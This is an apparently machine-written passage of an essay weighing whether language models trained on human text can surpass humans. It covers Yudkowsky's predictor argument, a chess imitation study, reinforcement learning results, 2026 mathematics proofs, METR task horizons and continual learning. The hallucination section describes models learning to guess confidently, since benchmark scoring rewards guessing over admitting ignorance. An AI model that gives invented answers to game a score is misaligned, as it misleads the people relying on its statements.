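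The most direct evidence that video helps with physical skills comes from Odyssey-3, which a Californian company trained on internet videos, recordings of video games and physics simulations. Inc. Russia reports that it controlled several robot arms after a few dozen hours of demonstrations, and that the robots corrected failed grasps even though the demonstrations included none. A separate controller trained on about two hours of one video game could play another without further training. These are the company's own accounts. On a physics test, Odyssey-3 scored 66.1 when a selection method picked one of eight videos for each task, and 63.4 on average without this selection.

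If these results hold up, they support LeCun's view that video teaches things that are hard to learn from text, but they are also evidence against his view that generating video is the wrong way to learn them. The success of a system like Atlas would not necessarily support the broad claim, because Atlas learned from text and the visible world at the same time rather than starting as a text predictor.

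## Whether a model trained on human writing can surpass its authors

A common objection, even among experts, is that a system trained only to continue text as people would can at best write as well as they do. One commenter on a 2023 essay recalled skilled Google engineers saying that a neural network of any size cannot exceed human level, because the internet is human-level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in reply to the idea that a model trained on human writing cannot surpass the people who wrote it. He argues that this idea confuses predicting an author with being one, and that predicting can be much harder.

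### Harder than being the author

His clearest example uses hash functions, which scramble an input into a string of fixed length. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but if the function is well designed, the only practical way to recover the input is to guess. Suppose a web page lists thousands of hashes, each followed by the eight random letters that produced it. The author picked the letters first, ran a program to calculate the hash, and wrote it in front of them. A model trained on the page has to predict the letters from the hash.

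There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible eight-letter strings. A model that guesses uniformly at random has a loss of 26.1 nats on each string, and a model that could recover the string from its hash would have a loss of zero. The training task therefore rewards an ability that the page's author does not have.

Ordinary text has milder versions of the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. Writers spend hours on a passage that the model must predict token by token as it reads. Yudkowsky also points out that predicting which mistake someone will make takes more knowledge than making it.

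Tom Shlomi, replying to the essay, added that texts often give an outcome before its causes. If a chess record names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could produce strong play when prompted with a record that says White wins. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that this would help much, arguing that a model trained only on human games would learn how humans play and would lose badly to a chess engine built to win.

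### What training leaves unlearned

The objection is therefore wrong about the task, which keeps rewarding improvement well past human level, but it could still be right about the models. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrated the difference in his reply with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of its games, as it would by chance, has not learned to break the encryption, and the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of its ability.

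The list of hashes is like the digits of π in that a partial method is no better than guessing, so gradual training is unlikely to find a complete one. Jan Kulveit, another researcher who replied, made the point more generally. The fact that people would benefit from predicting lottery numbers tells us very little about what they can do. A network has limited capacity, and training will tend to use it where it reduces the loss most easily.

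A model can also have an ability without showing it. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who accurately portrays her character's mistakes while knowing better. Similarly, a model that understood chess better than the players in its training data would still play at their level when asked to continue one of their games, because moves at that level are the most accurate continuation.

Christiano agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human. For weaker models, he asked whether the most useful reasoning is what they do internally to make a prediction, or what they produce by predicting what a person would write. For example, one could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, or to predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying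 the steps people take. He expected each method to be better in some ways, but copied reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work. It is less obvious how a model that depends on copied reasoning could surpass the people it copies, though it might apply their methods faster or combine them in new ways.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether imitation alone can produce a player better than any it imitates. They took about a billion games from the chess site Lichess and trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the game records one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. The models received neither the rules nor a representation of the board. To rate the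 models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three of its levels.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but only at a low temperature. The temperature setting controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each option with the probability the model assigns it. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely option.

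The reason this helps is visible in what an ideal predictor learns from k players:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x, and f̄ is the average over all the players. If the program samples from f̄, its expected results are the average of the players' results, which cannot be better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this under simplified assumptions. If the program always chooses the most likely move instead, this amounts to a majority vote among the players.

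Suppose 100 chess players face the same position. Forty find the right move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different blunders. A model that samples moves in these proportions plays the right move 40% of the time, while a model that picks the most popular move plays it every time. If all 60 had made the same blunder, the second model would always play it. Picking the most popular move therefore removes errors that differ from player to player, but not errors they share.

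In the 1000-capped model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. The gain exceeded 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly lose through occasional blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes such mistakes. In positions common enough to compare, moves were indeed less varied in the datasets with higher rating caps.

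This disproves the simplest form of the objection, since a pure text predictor played better than everyone it had learned from. But the improvement was modest, and it depended on the right move already being the most popular one. A majority vote cannot produce an answer that nobody in the data knows, and Zhang and colleagues say their experiment gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

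### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't require human examples. When developers use it for mathematics and programming, the model writes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A correct solution gets the full reward even if no person would have written it, so the objection that a model cannot surpass the people whose writing it learned from no longer applies. Programs that learned Go in this general way, by playing and being scored on the result, found new strategies and surpassed the best human players.

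The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in 2025 with its model DeepSeek-R1, and showed that developers could apply it to a base model without first training the model on worked examples. Many people took the results to mean that models were learning new ways to reason on their own, such as checking their work and refining an answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned this by giving base models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

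pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 2% of the time will usually look incompetent on a single attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 independent attempts.

With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than the same model after reinforcement learning. During one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved in 256 attempts fell steadily, because the model became more reliable on some problems and lost the ability to solve others.

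Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful attempts at the hardest solvable problems in one set, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The base models also assigned high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning expanded the set of problems it could solve.

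Earlier studies had found hints of the same pattern, including DeepSeek's own study of a single model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model when training follows a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters with fairly short training runs, and left open whether much more training would change the result.

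Even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, saying that an ability was "already in the base model" means less for long problems than for short ones. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a base model chooses each step correctly half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about 1 in 10³⁰, so no practical number of attempts would find it. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%. Training would then have put the proof within the model's reach, even though the base model could already produce every step. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has a related limit, since even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution given enough attempts.

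### Zahavy's missing jump

A model could become very reliable at reasoning and still be unable to come up with a new idea to reason about. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes this argument about scientific discovery. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, starts from three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. They are easy to see in a house where the lights go out whenever the oven and the kettle are both on:

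- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Someone who knows about the fault and sees both appliances running can predict that the lights will go out.
- Induction finds a rule from repeated cases. After five power cuts with both appliances on, the person works out the pattern.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result. The person comes home to a dark house and guesses that someone was making tea while the oven was on, or suggests a kind of fault that nobody had considered.

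Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces a new scientific theory. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was hardly anything wrong with Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory assumes. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. The best-known confirmation of general relativity, the bending of starlight near the Sun, was observed only after Einstein had finished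 the theory.

Deduction needs premises, and Einstein found the crucial one in 1907, when he realised that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Similarly, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space would see dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this conclusion by imagining physical sensations, not by manipulating words, and that a machine would need something similar. He proposes simulated worlds in which a system can intervene, for instance by cutting a lift's cable, and see what happens.

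Zahavy concedes that a current language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity, including the orbit of Mercury. It might even have avoided Einstein's worst detour. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak gravity. Finding that mistake took two years. Zahavy also accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's theory and the newer theory of electromagnetism by searching the scientific literature.

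That last concession weakens his case, because it means the writing of the time contained a sign that something was wrong, even if the astronomical data did not. The argument about sensation is weaker still. Einstein's recollections are evidence of how Einstein thought, but another system might reach the same idea by a different route, and people had also written a great deal about falling. Zahavy tested no models, so the "structurally incapable" claim is a hypothesis drawn from one historical case.

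### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematicians have since had many AI results to examine. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the start of this run to May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, describes where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

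Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent groups confirmed it within a day. A team later cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026).

Claude's training text could not have contained this proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a system that began as a text predictor has helped to do something that none of the people who wrote that text had done. Alpöge explains, in a letter that appears in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found the right situation in which to try them. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude's technical advances then went beyond his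 command of some of the mathematics.

It is harder to tell whether the proof contains a jump of Zahavy's kind. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said such a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. After an OpenAI model proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, researchers found many familiar ideas in its argument. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said people had toyed with these ideas but had not managed to put them together. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that he thought at first glance that the full proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to know how much was new theory and how much was existing technique. Alpöge says the argument descends from an older one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

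Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not yet know what it was. Besides proving statements, mathematicians build theories that explain why statements are true or false. Hindustan Times gives the example of a calculator, which could not have subtracted three from two before somebody developed the concept of negative numbers. When the proof appeared, mathematicians could not yet tell whether AI had learned to build theories.

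Zahavy can accept all of this, because he limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences, and a proof works within axioms that people have already chosen. But he says that the need for an abductive jump is universal. The boundary between deduction and abduction is also less clear in practice than in his definitions. Checking a proof is pure deduction, but finding one means guessing which intermediate statements might be true and worth proving, long before anyone can check that they help. Alpöge was especially struck by Claude's guess at how many times to repeat a key construction. Language models can probably make some jumps, if a jump means proposing a fruitful idea that does not follow from the evidence. These results do not test whether they can make jumps in the narrower sense of inventing the basic principles of a new physical theory.

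Choosing experiments would be a closer test, because a good choice requires a hypothesis about something unknown. Researchers could give a model and a group of human experts the same open problem and the same budget, let each decide which experiments to run, and compare what they learned. Quick results, though, would still give the model an advantage that Einstein lacked.

The mathematical results are the best support so far for the broad claim, which allows for training beyond text prediction, but they cover only part of it. A proof checker gives a model unlimited reliable feedback. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability will not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding.

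They give much less support to the narrow claim that predicting text is enough by itself. Claude had been through post-training, and it worked with a proof checker and an expert mathematician. Nobody has shown that a base model could have found the proof without them. Yue and colleagues give the narrow claim some support, since in their tests models had already learned from prediction the reasoning that reinforcement learning later made reliable. But people had already solved those problems, and it took an outside checker to tell which of a base model's 256 attempts was right.

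### Models that stop in the past

A cleaner test would be whether a model trained only on human writing could make a discovery that its training text could not contain. Demis Hassabis proposed such a test in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as AGI. That is a much higher standard than matching a capable human, since almost no human could pass.

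Several groups have built models of roughly this kind. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, the largest such model that its developers knew of. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes on his blog that talkie's developers want to find out whether such models can come up with inventions made after their cut-off dates, and that they cite Hassabis's question. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models of pre-1918 Polish and lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

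*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well some of these models predict text from before and after their cut-offs. The figures are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
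| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

All the models, including the modern Llama model, do worse on later text, as one would expect if the future contains things they cannot predict. Performance on later text is weak evidence of whether a model can invent things, because a model could guess the style of a 1920s newspaper without anticipating any discoveries.

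These models have also been trained on too little text for a fair attempt at discovering relativity. Talkie was trained on about a sixtieth as much text as Kimi K2. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of the 20 trillion typical for a large model today. If they fail, the cause could be a lack of text rather than a limit of prediction. If one succeeded, its developers would have to rule out leaks of later text, such as a modern introduction in a scanned edition of an old book. The success would support the narrow claim only if it came from a base model.

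Hassabis's cut-off date of 1911 also makes Zahavy's argument harder to test. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1911 could read about the jump. It would mainly have to do the part that Zahavy thinks a language model could already manage. A test of the jump itself would need training text that ends before 1907.

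## Accumulating errors and learning after training

Claude and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines, which counts against a well-known objection to language models. Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that errors accumulate as a model writes, so a long answer is almost certain to fail. Other critics think the more serious limit is that a model stops learning when its training ends.

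### Multiplying the chance of error

LeCun's argument starts from the probability e that any one token takes the answer off course. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 0.99^100 = 36.6% of the time. If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 0.999^1,000 = 36.8% of the time. A tenfold cut in the error rate therefore lets the model write only ten times as much at the same reliability. With e at 0.001, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts.

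The formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that a model can never recover from one. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens follow easily from grammar and the text around them, while perhaps 5% to 10% depend on distant context. They propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower rate for the rest. Suppose a 1,000-token answer involves 20 key decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are almost always right. The answer is then correct 82% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

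This helps less if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length. If 9% of tokens are key, the same answer has 90 key decisions and is right 40% of the time, and that probability still falls exponentially as answers get longer. Arbuzov and colleagues predict a gentler decline because they expect the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the length, but they have not measured this.

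Recovering from errors probably matters more. A model that catches and fixes nine errors in ten has an effective error rate of 0.001 per token instead of 0.01, so it gets a 100-token answer right 90% of the time instead of 37%. An outside checker such as Lean can do better still, because it rejects any faulty step in a proof and the model can then try again. We therefore can't infer much from the length of a finished proof about how many mistakes the model made while writing it.

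Errors can also make further errors more likely, in which case the formula overestimates the model's reliability. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that models writing out a long multiplication often got the last digit wrong, even though it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. They did better when given the correct earlier digits. One possible explanation is that text containing one mistake often contains more, so a model trained to predict text is likely to follow one mistake with another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) discusses a more general problem called exposure bias, in which a model that has made an error has to continue from text unlike the text it trained on.

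### Training that hides the hard step

LeCun's argument applies even to a model that has learned its task well but occasionally makes a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that next-token training can prevent a model from learning the task in the first place. In this training, known as teacher forcing, the model always predicts the next token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written different ones itself.

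They demonstrate the problem with a simple path-finding task. The task uses a star with five arms, each a chain of numbered points leading away from the centre. The model is given a shuffled list of the links between points, the centre, and the endpoint of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that endpoint.

Only the first step outwards is difficult. To choose the right arm, the model has to trace the path back from the end, or follow each arm until it finds the one that reaches the end. After that, each point has only one link leading further out, so the model can look up the next point.

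During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps before it predicts each new one. It quickly learns to predict every token except the first by looking up links. It then has only the first token from which to learn the whole search, and a partly learned search is no better than a guess. When the trained model writes its own path, it picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly, so with five arms it is right 20% of the time.

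Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed in this way. But the same networks could learn to write the path backwards, because every step from the end of an arm towards the centre is a lookup. This suggests that the order of the training text caused the failure, not a lack of capacity.

Ordinary writing rarely hides a plan so completely. A story contains hints of its ending, and a model that picks up some of those hints predicts the text slightly better. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, plans its rhymes in advance. A model that reasons before it answers can also trace the arm backwards in its notes and then write the path forwards. Reinforcement learning rewards this because the score depends on the finished path. The result therefore counts against the narrow claim much more than the broad one.

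### Why models state falsehoods

A model can also make errors in a very short answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it gave wrong dates. They prove that training would produce such errors even if every statement in the training data were true.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a collection that is half true statements and half plausible false ones. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can sort them, by accepting those it considers likely enough. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from some usually small corrections,

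rate of false statements when writing ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes when sorting

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody could tell a right answer from a wrong one without having seen it. If a fifth of the people whose birthdays appear in the training data have theirs mentioned only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid the error by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often discourages this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess therefore can't lower the score. If a wrong answer lost three points, an answer with probability p of being right would have an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), so the model should answer only when p is above 75%.

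Their analysis applies to any system that has to produce statements about facts it cannot work out, including people. It does not rely on next-word prediction or the transformer design, so it gives no particular reason to abandon language models. Better scoring should reduce the falsehoods, but it would also leave more questions unanswered.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well models handle long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, not how long the model works. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

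Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that LeCun's formula has a natural counterpart here. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as with radioactive decay:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The horizons in the table come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last column shows the result of applying Ord's formula to them.

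| Model | 50% time horizon | Implied chance of failing per minute of human work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 75% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 16% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 0.38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 0.10% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion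 times for the new tasks are estimates.

Ord's formula also predicts that an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 80% horizons were shorter, between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizons. The success rate therefore starts to drop sooner than Ord's formula predicts, then declines more slowly. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in 2026 and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

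Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this doesn't follow, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. An agent quickly fails at long tasks of a difficult kind, so most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier kinds. The average success rate can then level off even if the risk within each task never changes.

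Two attempts at a one-hour task expose an agent to failure for as long as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, the agent should therefore succeed on both attempts about as often as it succeeds on a single attempt at a task twice as long. In METR's first set of data, the five leading models succeeded on both attempts more often than that. This could mean that their risk of failure rises during a task, or only that the time humans take is a poor measure of difficulty. In METR's second set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

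So nobody knows whether errors accumulate within a task faster or more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. But the formula permanently limits language models only if e cannot fall much further, and the horizons suggest that e has already fallen about a thousandfold in just over three years.

AI agents are much less reliable on real work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, had the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group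 Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Real work is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks that the company's staff delegated to agents:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the risk of failure were constant and equal across tasks, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

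Hours of debugging require a lot of planning, so the planning failure Bachmann and Nagarajan described does not seem severe in practice. However, all the recent models had been trained with reinforcement learning and may have learned to plan that way. The evidence is much weaker for falsehoods. A program can check most of METR's original tasks, and a failed test reveals a mistake while there is still time to fix it, but a model that invents someone's birthday gets no such signal.

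Models also perform worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such work, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

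### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection than any error rate. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people and do not find out for themselves what to do. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning from experience means acting towards a goal, seeing what happens, and acting differently as a result.

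2. In pretraining, a model takes no actions, and its predictions have no effect on the text that follows.

3. The text records what people said and did, not what would have happened if the model had done something else.

Conclusion: pretraining teaches a model what a person would say, not which actions work.

Text describes many consequences, such as the fever in the doctors' notes on a new disease, but a reader can't intervene to test what caused them. Medical records might show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but only because doctors had given it to the healthier ones. A doctor can run a trial to find out whether the drug works, while a model in pretraining learns the answer only if someone else has already run the trial and written about it.

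In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton predicted that AI systems would soon learn mainly from their own actions, because human data was running out in fields such as mathematics and coding. They wanted agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, with rewards based on measurable results in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. Their example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice.

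This is an argument against the narrow claim. AlphaProof's history fits the broad claim fairly well, since it began with human examples and then went beyond them. Developers now train language models on checkable problems in much the same way. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, believe the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture in advance, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it acts.

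### Learning on the job

Current models mostly don't learn after training. A model can use anything in the conversation or the files it is given, but its parameters stay the same however many people it works for. In June 2025, Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He argued that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, notice their own failures and make small improvements.

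The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, but new training tends to destroy old knowledge. A network uses the same parameters for many skills, and gradient descent changes them to improve performance on the new material, even if this makes older skills worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

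IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three broad kinds of solution. A model can rehearse older data alongside the new, add fresh capacity for new skills, or protect the parameters that matter most. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, takes the last approach by adding a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the old training, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on it. λ sets how strongly the old values are protected. If it is too low, the network forgets old skills, and if it is too high, the network can hardly learn new ones.

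Google's Nested Learning is a more recent attempt, in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly. A prototype called Hope did better than a standard transformer on several language tests. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said the method did not solve forgetting. He also pointed out that businesses trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day, so developers have a reason to keep parameters fixed even if they learn how to update them safely.

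Opinions differ widely on how hard the remaining problem is. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. But in the 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel still treats continual learning as a breakthrough to come.

He also gives the developers' best reply, that they may not need it. If employees take six months to become useful, a model might keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can read while working. Training on a huge variety of tasks could make it good at learning from that context, and the enormous cost of training would matter little when spread over billions of conversations.

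Patel doubts that this will be enough, because reinforcement learning works best when a model can attempt the same task thousands of times. Developers can make a thousand copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout, although developers can build imitation websites for practice. Nobody can replicate an election or a new company and run it a thousand times, so an agent that has to master such things must learn a lot from very few attempts.

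### How much practice people need

On this point Sutskever largely agrees with the critics. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He thought the second would have the better career, and that current models are like the first but even more extreme. He used this comparison to explain why models can do brilliantly on tests and then make elementary mistakes in ordinary use.

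People appear to learn very efficiently when judged by the raw figures. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. The driving figures below use LeCun's 20 hours of lessons and count his "billions of hours" of data for self-driving cars as one billion.

| What is compared | Person | Machine | Ratio |
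|---|---|---|---|
| Language | under 100 million words | 15.5 trillion tokens (Kimi K2) | over 100,000 |
| Driving lessons | 20 hours | 1 billion hours | 50 million |
| Driving, counting all waking life to age 17 | about 100,000 hours | 1 billion hours | 10,000 |

The ratio for driving shrinks by a factor of 5,000 if we count the teenager's earlier life. The language ratio is also misleading, because Kimi K2 learned several languages, a great deal of science and how to program, and no child learns all that from 100 million words.

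The BabyLM Challenge makes a fairer comparison by asking researchers to train models on no more text than a child might encounter, either 10 million or 100 million words. The best entries in 2023 did better on the competition's tests of grammar, understanding of short texts and generalisation than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the apparent gap in learning grammar may therefore come from how developers usually train models, not from a limit of neural networks. But the contestants could train on the same text many times, and the tests did not require anything like a teenager's general competence.

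A common reply is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining might be comparable to that history rather than to one childhood. Chollet's definition of intelligence requires counting such built-in knowledge, although the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte.

Sutskever accepts this reply for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for a very long time, but finds it less convincing for language, mathematics and programming. People learn those well even though they are recent, which suggests to him that people have a better learning method. His argument is strongest for programming, since evolution has had no time to prepare anyone for it. Language is much older, though, and people may learn even programming by reusing abilities that evolved for other purposes.

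### Learning an unfamiliar game

If pretraining corresponds to evolution, trained models should be compared with people on how quickly they learn something new. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's puzzle tests, comes closer to measuring this than an exam does. It consists of small interactive games with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out how the game responds and what counts as winning, and then win without wasting too many moves.

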